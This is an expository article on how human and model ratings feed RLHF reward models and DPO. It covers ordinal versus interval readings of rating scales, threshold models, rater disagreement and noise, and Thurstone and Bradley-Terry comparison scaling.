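# Rating scales in human feedback: ordinal and interval readings, ties, and weighting by certainty or agreement

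## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it in a further stage, post-training, so that it follows instructions and answers usefully. Part of post-training uses tasks that a computer can check, such as a sum with one right result or a program that must pass a test. Such checks cannot settle which of two explanations is clearer, so developers also use raters, who are people (or, in some projects, other language models) who read and judge answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF alongside two other parts of post-training, practice on example answers and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. He credits RLHF mainly with shaping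 style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

### From one judgement to a changed model

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four raters for each. The prompt was "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One model worked through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while another took 53 words and left the choice to personal taste.

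When a rater prefers one answer to another, the record consists of the prompt, both answers and a label marking the preferred one. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the datasets open to outside analysis often include a timestamp and sometimes an identifier for the rater, but usually nothing about workload, breaks or what the rater had read beforehand.

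Developers pool thousands of these records and commonly use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a score. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

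Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity inside σ is the reward difference. A difference of 0 means an even chance that a rater prefers A, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so as to shrink the loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the label:

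L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ is the one the rater rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training adjusts the reward model most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

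In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point. If enough raters preferred brevity on questions like the necklace one, the model's replies get shorter, including on prompts that no rater saw, and mistakes in the labels spread to new prompts in the same way.

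Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same records but updates the language model directly, with no separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training, and β is a positive constant that holds the model closer to the copy the larger it is. The term β log(π/π₀) stands where the reward stood in the Bradley-Terry loss. Both losses register which answer won and nothing more. A narrow win and a landslide count the same unless the developer changes the formula to make use of graded labels.

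### What raters answer

The simplest method is to have raters score one answer at a time. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of his course on the subject, words the request as "Rate this completion 1-5". Raters for *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities. In a forced choice, raters see two answers and must reply A or B to the question "Which response is better?" Adding "about the same" as an option allows a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, offered a tie and two strengths of preference: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better.

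A seven-level graded preference has three strengths on each side ("much better", "better", "slightly better") and a midpoint. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offered raters the six strengths, coded −3 to −1 and 1 to 3, but withheld the midpoint to discourage noncommittal ratings. The seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs too bad to compare. Scores of 0 arose only when the team averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result, so that −1, −1 and 1 became 0. The team left the pairs that scored 0, 22% of the total, out of training.

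Ratings and comparisons of the same answers give different information. Two answers can both deserve a 3 even when one is clearly preferable. Wang and colleagues had ratings and comparisons for the same pairs, and when two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently leaned towards one of them in 45.5% of cases. Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

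### What the numbers can mean

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted measurements into four levels. On a nominal scale, numbers are only names, as when a dataset codes mathematics prompts as 1 and cooking prompts as 2. An ordinal scale also ranks things, so a 4 is above a 3, but by an unknown amount. On an interval scale, equal numerical differences stand for equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so we can say that a rater who spends 60 seconds on an answer takes twice as long as one who spends 30.

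The difference between ordinal and interval ratings matters when someone averages them. Suppose three raters give one answer 4, 4 and 4, and another answer 5, 5 and 1. The means are 4 and 3.67, so the first answer wins. But if the numbers show only order, the top category could just as well be coded as 8. The same judgements would then give the second answer a mean of 5.67, and it would win. The median puts the second answer ahead under either coding. Stevens therefore allowed medians for ordinal data but reserved means for interval data and above. Many researchers reject this restriction, arguing that the steps between categories are usually similar enough in size for averages to be useful. Whether the steps are similar depends on how raters perceive quality.

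A "Likert rating" of a model's answer is normally one response to one question, which makes it a Likert-type item rather than a Likert scale. The scale that Rensis Likert, an American social psychologist, devised in 1932 adds up a respondent's agreement or disagreement with a set of statements, typically eight or more, about one attitude. Errors on single statements partly cancel in the total, which gives researchers some grounds for treating it as an interval measure. Those grounds don't apply to a single rating, because it isn't a total.

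### Five sources of preference noise

Preference noise is the part of recorded preferences that would change if the rating were repeated, or that does not reflect the quality being measured. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among raters, traces this noise to the data, the task and the raters. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Dividing the causes more finely helps with judgements of model answers, because different causes need different remedies.

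When two answers are about equally good, a rater is almost as likely to prefer one as the other, but a forced choice records this near-guess as a full preference. Such pairs are common. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated preference probabilities for four public datasets and found that the preference was vague for most pairs in three of them.

Raters also make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, skimming, or missing an error. Liu and colleagues model this by assuming that a rater reads a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks either response with equal probability. If careful raters prefer A with probability p, the recorded rate of preference for A is ηp + (1 − η)/2. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.8, the rate is 0.82, so inattention weakens the preference without reversing it. When a pair is evenly matched, the rate is one half for any η, so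 ratings of such pairs can't be used to identify careless raters.

Raters may draw the line between "slightly better" and "better" in different places, and one rater may grow stricter over an afternoon while perceiving the answers exactly as before. This changes the recorded strength of a preference, or moves it into or out of the tie category, but does not reverse which answer is preferred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern consistent with this. Preferences clustered around "better" on either side for prompts handled by the contractor Scale AI, but around the middle of the scale for those handled by another contractor, Translated. Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts. But Translated's raters had different prompts, in languages other than English, and the paper also suggests that these were easier, so the answers differed less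 in quality. The data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

Other preferences do not exist until someone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or built an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, they found a rater who had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifty raters choose between answers and then justify their choices, but on four trials each, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They did not notice in 91% of the 200 trials. This evidence is weaker than it looks because raters saw no side-by-side comparison at that stage and may have forgotten unfamiliar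 text. Still, a rater who can fluently defend the opposite choice probably did not hold the original one firmly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, so far without data, that stress or distressing work pushes many raters' preferences in the same direction, in which case averaging their ratings would not remove the shift.

Finally, raters can have different tastes. Some prefer the 356-word answer about necklaces and others the 53-word one, and each may choose the same way every time. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements by hand and found that length was among the causes in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while factual errors and broken outputs were among the causes in only 14% and 24%. Stable differences in taste are noise only if the developer wants one standard for everybody. Raters can also disagree consistently because they interpret the criterion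 differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Clearer instructions can fix that, but asking the same rater again will not detect it.

### How often raters disagree

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same label to the same item. Published figures vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Some compare two people's ratings, and others compare one person's ratings at different times. The table also includes *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), in which pairs of Korean-speaking raters completed a half-hour training session and then scored the same answers using a scoring guide and a reference answer.

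| What the figure measures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in MultiPref on which raters favoured opposite answers | 39% | Zhang and colleagues |
| The same for HelpSteer2, with preferences computed by subtracting ratings | 24% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Two raters' 1–5 scores for one answer | identical 52.2%, one point apart 30.7% | *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* |
| New raters' choices that matched the stored labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset from 2022 | 56.1% | Wu |
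| Same rater, same pair, three days later: same answer preferred | 68.0% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| Same rater, similar prompts: scores at least 15 points apart out of 100 | 19.9% (PRISM), 35.7% (PluriHarms) | Ghafouri and colleagues |

The 39% and 24% figures exclude comparisons on which every label was a tie or a slight preference. They also depend on the number of raters. If each of four raters independently prefers A with probability 0.8, any two of them will disagree on 32% of comparisons, but the four will not be unanimous on 59%. The HH-RLHF figure should be compared with the 50% that coin flips would reach, and the dataset's own researchers had agreed with its raters only 63% of the time.

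Figures for a single rater exclude stable differences between people, but they still show far from perfect consistency. The 68.0% figure comes from only ten raters and 75 comparisons, and it counts a switch to "about the same" as a change. Preferences that began as "much better" held up in 73.9% of cases and those that began as "slightly better" in 58.6%, but with samples of 46 and 29, the gap could be due to chance. The PluriHarms figure, from a dataset of harm ratings, overstates inconsistency because four of the seven prompt pairs behind it differed in harmfulness and deserved different scores. On the three pairs with the same meaning, 29.2% of repeated ratings differed by more than 15 points.

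Many papers report agreement as Cohen's kappa instead of a percentage. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 is the agreement that random labelling would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual version for ratings squares the distance between labels, so a two-point difference on a 1–5 scale counts four times as much as a one-point difference. This assumes that the categories are evenly spaced. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues initially found 0.489 for their graded preferences. This rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those lay more than two points apart. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs that averaged to 0. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated after outlying labels and disputed pairs were removed. Filtering doesn't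 change how raters judged, so 0.489 is a better guide to how far they agreed than the kappas near 0.9, which describe only the labels that were kept.

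## Non-linear perception and the spacing of rating categories

A rater who scores an answer 4 out of 5 converts an impression that varies by degrees into one of five labels. Statisticians describe this step with a threshold model, in which the impression is a point on a line, four thresholds divide the line into five segments, and the label shows which segment contains the point. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, and the two end segments have no outer limit, so a very good answer and a superb one can both score 5.

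### From impression to category

The ordered-probit model turns this picture into probabilities. It treats impressions of an answer as varying around an average μ, in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that the rating is k is then

P(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ) / σ)

Here τₖ is the threshold between category k and the next one up, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The first term is 1 for the highest category, which has no upper threshold, and the second term is 0 for the lowest, which has no lower threshold. The line has no natural zero or unit, so analysts set both by convention, often with σ = 1, and estimate the thresholds from the ratings.

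Suppose the thresholds lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with σ = 1. An answer with an average impression of 0 then gets a mean rating of 3.00, and answers at 1, 2 and 3 get 3.93, 4.62 and 4.93. These three equal improvements in impression raise the mean rating by 0.93, 0.69 and 0.31 points. The thresholds are evenly spaced, so the increases shrink entirely because the top category covers every impression above 1.5.

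*What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) fits models of this kind to people's ratings of machine-written text. In these models, μ depends on the system that wrote the text, the rater and the item. A generous rater has a higher μ for everything, which yields the same probabilities as lower thresholds would. Ratings alone therefore cannot show whether such a rater liked the texts more or demanded less for a 4.

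### Non-linear perception

The idea that perception bends comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference in weight people can notice grows in proportion to the weight. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 needs about 1,020 grams to notice a difference from 1,000. Gustav Fechner, in 1860, counted each just-noticeable difference as one equal unit of sensation and derived a logarithmic law:

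S = c log(I / I₀)

S is the strength of the sensation, I is the physical intensity, I₀ is the weakest intensity a person can detect, and c is a constant. Under this law, doubling the intensity adds the same amount to the sensation whether the starting intensity is weak or strong.

Stevens, who also devised the four levels of measurement, proposed a different curve in 1957 after asking people to assign numbers directly to their sensations. In his power law, S = kIᵃ, the exponent a is about 0.33 for brightness, 1 for the length of a line and 3.5 for electric shock. Doubling a light's intensity makes it look only about 26% brighter, while doubling a current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong, so the curve can bend either way. In the same year, Stevens and Eugene Galanter compared these direct estimates with ratings in numbered categories. For loudness and other kinds of intensity,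 the relation between the two was not a straight line, because the low categories covered narrower ranges of sensation than the high ones.

Thresholds can also move with the company an item keeps. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, holds that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the lowest and highest items they have in mind, and partly by its rank among them:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

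R is the item's position in the range, from 0 at the lowest item to 1 at the highest. F is the share of the other items that it outranks, and w, often near one half in experiments, sets the balance between R and F. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, an answer is worth 60, and w is one half. If the other answers are worth 20, 30, 40 and 100, it lies halfway up the range and outranks three of the four, so J is 0.625, or 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the others are worth 20, 80, 90 and 100, it is still halfway up the range but outranks only one, so J is 0.375, or 2.5, a full point lower for the same answer. A rater who moves from a weak model's answers to a strong model's could become stricter in the same way.

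How much of this applies to judging text is uncertain. The laws of Fechner and Stevens relate a sensation to a quantity that an instrument can measure. No instrument measures helpfulness, so Weber's law for answer quality is only an analogy. An experimenter could test a narrower version of the law, for example by adding one, two or three errors to an answer and recording how far the ratings fall.

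The evidence for context effects is more direct. In an essay-marking experiment (Daly and Dickson-Markman, 1982), readers gave an average essay lower marks after strong essays than after weak ones. The numerals printed on a scale also affect responses, as shown by two survey experiments reviewed in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026). In one, respondents chose the lower half of an 11-point scale less often when its ends read −5 and +5 than when they read 0 and 10, although the verbal labels were identical. Respondents took the negative numbers to mean the presence of an opposite quality, whereas 0 suggested only the absence of the quality being rated. In the other, changing the numerals on a seven-point scale from 1 to 7 to a range of −3 to +3 moved responses towards the positive end.

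### What uneven spacing breaks

One curve relates an answer's quality to the rater's impression of it, and a second relates that impression to a rating category. If neither curve ever falls, a single rater's ratings preserve the order of the answers, even if the curves are far from linear. Apart from random variation, an answer that makes a better impression never gets a lower rating, though it may get the same one.

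Averaging ratings assumes that the categories are equally spaced, and non-linear perception breaks that assumption. Suppose a rater scores two systems on three prompts each and gives 3, 3 and 3 to system A, and 1, 5 and 5 to system B. The means are 3.00 and 3.67, so B ranks higher. Now suppose that the rater's five categories correspond to impressions of 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8, which makes the step from 1 to 2 four times as large as the step from 4 to 5. The means become 6.00 and 5.33, and A ranks higher. B's two best answers together gain 4 points over A's, but its worst answer loses 6. Anyone who averages the raw numbers in effect assumes that two rises from 3 to 5 outweigh one fall from 3 to 1.

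Pooling ratings from people with different thresholds can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose a strict rater would give one answer 3 and another 2, while a lenient rater would give them 5 and 4. Both prefer the first answer, but if the strict rater rates only the first and the lenient rater only the second, the second wins by 4 to 3. Having both people rate both answers fixes this case, because each rater's strictness then affects both answers equally. It helps less when raters use different amounts of the scale, because a person whose ratings range from 1 to 5 moves the average more than one who stays between 3 and 4.

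Raters given the same instructions can still have different thresholds. In *SHOE* (2026), raters used the same written criteria and a scale from 0 to 4 to score the similarity between descriptions of people interacting with objects. All used the full range, but one gave 0 more often than the others, another gave 4 most often, and two gave mostly middle scores. They agreed well on items whose most common score was 0 or 4 and less well on those in between. The threshold model predicts this difference in agreement, because an item far out in an end segment has only one threshold near it, while an item in the middle has two.

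A change of context has the same effect as a change of rater. If a rater scores one answer among weak ones and another among strong ones, they apply different thresholds to the two, and the worse answer may get the higher score.

Non-linear perception also complicates graded preferences. Suppose impressions follow Fechner's logarithm and a rater says "slightly better" whenever two impressions differ by one small fixed step. If that step separates qualities of 10 and 12 near the bottom of the scale, it separates 50 and 60 near the top, so the same label covers 2 units of quality in one pair and 10 in the other. This difference does not matter for predicting how much better an answer will feel, but ignoring it is an error when measuring the underlying quality, such as how many mistakes the answer avoids. It also complicates any training method that attaches one fixed number to each label.

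### False alarms, misses and inversions

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) reviewed the articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert". Every article that analyzed ordinal data used a metric model, which treats ratings as interval data. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to the alternatives, puts the number of these articles at 68. Liddell and Kruschke also showed that metric models can produce false alarms (differences that do not exist), misses (real differences that go undetected) and inversions (differences in the wrong direction).

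A figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* attributes all three errors to the mean rating's dependence on both the average impression and the spread of impressions. The evenly spaced thresholds from the example above produce the same effect. Each row below gives the impressions that one system's answers make and the resulting mean rating.

| System | Average impression | Standard deviation | Mean rating | Error when compared with system P |
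|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1 | 3.93 | – |
| Q | 1.0 | 3 | 3.49 | False alarm: equal averages look different |
| R | 1.5 | 3 | 3.72 | Inversion: the better system looks worse |
| S | 2.0 | 3 | 3.93 | Miss: the better system looks equal |

The top of the scale cuts off the best impressions that the erratic systems Q, R and S make, while their bad answers still lower the mean. More data would not help, because the mean ratings would only get closer to these same values. According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging several questions about the same thing does not help either. This weakens the case for treating true Likert scales as interval measures, because errors in the same direction do not cancel when the answers are added up.

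The errors in the table occur only when the spreads are unequal. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove that averages can reverse a preference even for a single rater who perceives the categories as equally wide. Their rater senses quality on a line from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number, so each rating overstates quality by between 0 and 1. A system's mean rating is therefore its mean quality plus its mean overstatement. If system X has higher mean quality than system Y, Y still gets the higher mean rating when its mean overstatement exceeds X's by more than X's lead in quality.

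Suppose system X writes two stories that are each worth 3.0, and system Y writes one worth 2.1 and one worth 3.1. X is better on average, by 3.0 to 2.6. But X's stories are rated 3 and 3, while Y's are rated 3 and 4, so Y's average rating is higher, by 3.5 to 3.0. Rounding up adds at most one point, so it can reverse the order of two systems only if their average qualities are less than one category apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that such small gaps are common, since new systems are often small improvements on old ones. The example is extreme, however, because when both systems' texts spread over several categories, rounding adds about half a point to each mean and leaves the difference between them nearly unchanged. The proof shows that reversals can happen even with evenly spaced categories, but not that they happen often.

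Researchers often try to correct ratings by z-scoring them, which means subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This can correct for a rater who is consistently strict or uses a narrow part of the scale. But it shifts and stretches the whole scale, so it cannot widen the step from 1 to 2 without also widening the step from 4 to 5. In the example of 3, 3, 3 against 1, 5, 5, system B stays ahead after z-scoring, whatever the true values of the categories. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that comparing how strongly different people feel requires them to agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and to give those outcomes the same scores. Reference texts can ensure this for translation, where there are recognisably right and wrong versions, but not for storytelling.

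Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ran an experiment in which ninety crowdworkers read stories written in response to five prompts by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The workers rated the stories from 1 to 5. They also estimated, from 0% to 100%, the chance that one writer was better than another, without being told which one was human. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model to do equally well. The percentages matched all five of these expectations, and the ratings matched only two. For example, workers gave the largest model a 57.5% chance of being better than the second largest, which was a statistically significant lead, but its 0.24-point lead in the ratings was not significant.

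The count of five against two overstates the contrast because it includes results that are significant only at the 10% level. At the more usual 5% level, the percentages no longer show that people beat the smallest model, and the ratings no longer show an unexpected difference between people and the largest model, so the count becomes four against three. Besides using different scales, raters gave percentages to compare writers as a whole but rated stories one at a time.

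Averaging can also make a study less sensitive without reversing its result. Howcroft and Rieser measured this loss by simulating comparisons of two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts each and 3 or 10 ratings per text. They took realistic thresholds and amounts of variation from ordered-probit models fitted to six sets of human ratings. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the distance between neighbouring thresholds to the whole distance. They simulated 100 experiments for each combination and analysed them with both an ordinal model and a linear model, which treats the ratings as equally spaced numbers.

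In the simulations, the ordinal model detected the difference between systems more often than the linear model in every setting. Its advantage was largest when the difference was small or the ratings varied a lot, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the linear model with 100. In the real datasets, nine of twelve differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. For a difference of that size, a study with 100 texts and three ratings of each would have an 80% chance of detecting it only with the ordinal model, unless the ratings varied unusually little. The simulated ratings came from the ordered-probit process that the ordinal model assumes, so its advantage on real ratings could be smaller.

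### The case for using averages

Geoffrey Norman, a specialist in medical education, argued in 2010 that the ordinary methods for comparing means are robust. A t test, the standard test for a difference between two means, requires the sample means to be roughly normally distributed. The means of moderately large samples usually are, even if the ratings are lopsided and take only five values. Norman also compared ordinary correlations with rank-based ones on real rating data and found them almost identical.

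Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, examines Stevens's restriction on averages and shows that recoding can also change the result of a significance test. When he codes four invented people's satisfaction with life as 1, 2, 3 and 4, pet owners do not differ significantly from the others (p = 0.106). They do differ significantly (p < 0.001) when he uses the codes 0, 1, 1000 and 1002, which preserve the order. But a researcher who uses 1 to 4 may not care whether the conclusion holds under such odd codes. Williams adds that the proofs behind t tests and regressions rely on assumptions about the distribution of errors, not about levels of measurement. Even Stevens allowed "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for averaging ordinal data, because it often led to fruitful results.

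Williams still thinks the type of scale matters. A scale that stops at 5 records every impression above its range as 5, so the error in a rating depends on the impression behind it, which violates an assumption of ordinary regression. He also rejects the claim that adding up many items creates an interval scale. Even if the total looks more like a bell curve, that is no evidence that its steps are equal.

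Norman largely answers a different question from Liddell and Kruschke. Norman's defence concerns whether a difference between mean ratings is real or due to chance. In the table above, the difference between P's 3.93 and Q's 3.49 is real, and a t test with enough ratings will detect it. But it would be a mistake to conclude that P makes the better impression on average, and the test's robustness to lopsided data does not prevent that mistake.

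Rank tests also require assumptions. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, an essay by a statistician, considers a treatment that leaves fewer people in the worst category of a health scale but more in the categories just above it. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse the worst category is, which the order of the categories alone cannot determine. A rank test still produces a result. If we compare each of system A's three ratings with each of system B's, B wins six of the nine comparisons, so a rank test leans towards B, as the raw mean does. Using that result means giving no extra weight to B's failure, which is also a value judgement.

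Some rank tests even rely on distances between ratings. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a popular choice for paired ratings, subtracts one rating from the other and then ranks the differences, which makes sense only if differences at separate points of the scale are comparable. In 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, they counted 84 uses of t tests on ordinal data and 61 of the signed-rank test, but only ten of cumulative link models, the family that includes ordered probit.

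Averages are easiest to defend when the mean rating is itself the target, as when a company has promised its customers an average of four stars. They are also fairly safe for comparing impressions when the same raters score every system, the systems' ratings are about equally spread out, and few ratings sit at the ends of the scale. The spacing of categories cannot change the winner if one system's share of ratings at or above each category is never lower than the other's and is sometimes higher. That system then has the higher mean under any increasing set of values. Systems A and B do not meet this condition: all of A's ratings are 2 or more, against two thirds of B's, but none of A's are 4 or more, against two thirds of B's. Averages are least trustworthy for small differences between good systems that receive many ratings of 5 and an occasional very low one.

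### How people use the points on a scale

Raters often choose the ends of a scale. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, analysed 3,608 spoken conversations about films between Amazon Alexa users and a chatbot. At the end of each conversation, the user rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again. The shares for ratings 1 to 5 were 10.7%, 11.2%, 15.7%, 18.4% and 44.0%. Online reviews of products and lodgings show a similar skew. An expert read 50 of the conversations that users had rated 5 and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

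Under the threshold model, this skew is compatible with almost evenly spaced categories. If impressions of the conversations follow a normal distribution, these shares place the thresholds at −1.24, −0.78, −0.32 and 0.15 standard deviations from the average, with gaps of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.47. But the top threshold is so close to the average that nearly half of all conversations fall above it and get the same rating, which hides any differences between them. Liang and colleagues cite internal Amazon studies in which users gave several conversations the same score but could still put them in a clear order.

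The share of ratings in each category determines the thresholds between categories only under an assumed distribution of impressions, and a different assumption would give different spacing. Separating the spacing from the distribution requires further information, such as ratings of the same items by several raters or direct comparisons between the items.

Trained raters can avoid the middle as well. In *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), expert raters scored questions about research papers from 1 to 5 for the effort they showed, their use of evidence and their grounding in the paper. After a quarter of the work, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, and the final scheme used yes or no for each criterion. The raters may have been reluctant to use the middle categories, or the criteria may suit two categories better than five, since a question either points to specific evidence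 in the paper or does not.

### How model raters use them

Language models used as raters show no common pattern. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rating single answers often gave those known to be preferred more than 8 on a 1–10 scale, but they scored the rejected ones only slightly lower, and ties were frequent. On a 1–5 scale, one version of Meta's Llama gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and a smaller model, InternLM2.5, did so in only 16.9%.

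Other model raters tend to avoid the top of the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), people marking essays put 25.4% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, but none of five automated raters from one family gave those levels more than 9.3% of the time on any trait. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model raters favoured scores nearer the centre. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps, and all 15 of its scores that the study compared across graders were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so the problem was in turning a judgement into a number. Because model raters differ in how they use the scale, no single correction can suit them all.

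The choice of numbers on a rating scale affects models as well as people. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen numerical scales and converted all the results to a 0–100 range. Compared with a 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores shifted by more than 10 points. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0–5 scale could explain shifts of at most 10 points, so these larger shifts had some other cause. On the familiar 0–10 scale, between 4.8% and 20.0% of scores shifted by more than 10 points, depending on the test. On less familiar scales, the average across tests was 16.0% for one running from 6.0 to 7.0 and 81.5% for one running from 6.2 to 7.2.

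Jo and colleagues found similar instability when five models scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Changing a single feature of the scale, such as the number of points or the use of negative numbers, moved scores by about a tenth of the range on average and moved about 20% of the texts into a different third of the scale. Detailed scoring guides did not reduce the effect.

A model rater can order answers reasonably well and still place them badly on the scale. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 set-ups of model raters with workers who had experience in the relevant occupation. Everyone scored answers to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. All 33 set-ups ordered answers to the same task better than chance, though none by a wide margin. The median set-up agreed with the workers on 63.1% of pairs,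 with ties counting as half. The workers found 61.1% of answers acceptable, but the share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across the set-ups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and a model trained on the workers' ratings ordered answers almost equally well, yet their average scores differed by 4.4 points.

An average score close to the workers' did not ensure a correct acceptance rate. One model's scores averaged only 0.12 points above the workers', but they bunched near the cut-off, and the model accepted 78.4% of the answers. Lyu and Thompson then remapped each set-up's scores to fit the workers' ratings while preserving the scores' order. This removed nearly all of the average error, but the remapped scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Only one worker rated each answer, so some of the unexplained variation may come from the workers' own thresholds and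 tastes.

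## How comparisons yield an interval scale

Raters who only say which of two answers is better never have to decide what counts as a 4 on a rating scale, so the spacing of its categories cannot distort their judgements. A single choice records only which answer the rater preferred, but many choices can also show how far apart the answers are in quality, because raters split more evenly when two answers are close.

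### From split choices to distances

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that no instrument can register, such as the excellence of handwriting or the severity of an opinion. As in the ordered-probit model, impressions of an item vary normally around an average, and people choose whichever of two items makes the stronger impression at the time. In the simplest version of his model, the impressions of the two items vary independently with the same standard deviation s, so

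P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (s√2))

where μ_A and μ_B are the average impressions. If the averages lie far apart, the weaker item almost never wins, and if they lie close together, it wins often. The share of choices that go to A therefore fixes the distance between the averages, in units of s√2.

The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but uses the logistic function in place of Φ. Solving it for the reward difference gives

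r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of choices that favour A.

| Share preferring A | Reward difference (Bradley-Terry) | Distance in units of s√2 (Thurstone) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value |

The percentages are not an interval scale, because under Bradley-Terry, going from 50% to 75% adds 1.10 to the reward difference, and so does going from 75% to 90%.

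If the rewards form an interval scale, the distances between them must add up, which we can check against raters' choices. Suppose 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. The distance from A to C should then be 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20, which means that 90% should prefer A to C. If only 70% do, no three rewards can reproduce all three percentages. The scale has no natural zero, and its unit is the amount of noise in the choices. A reward difference of 1 means that raters prefer the better answer 73% of the time.

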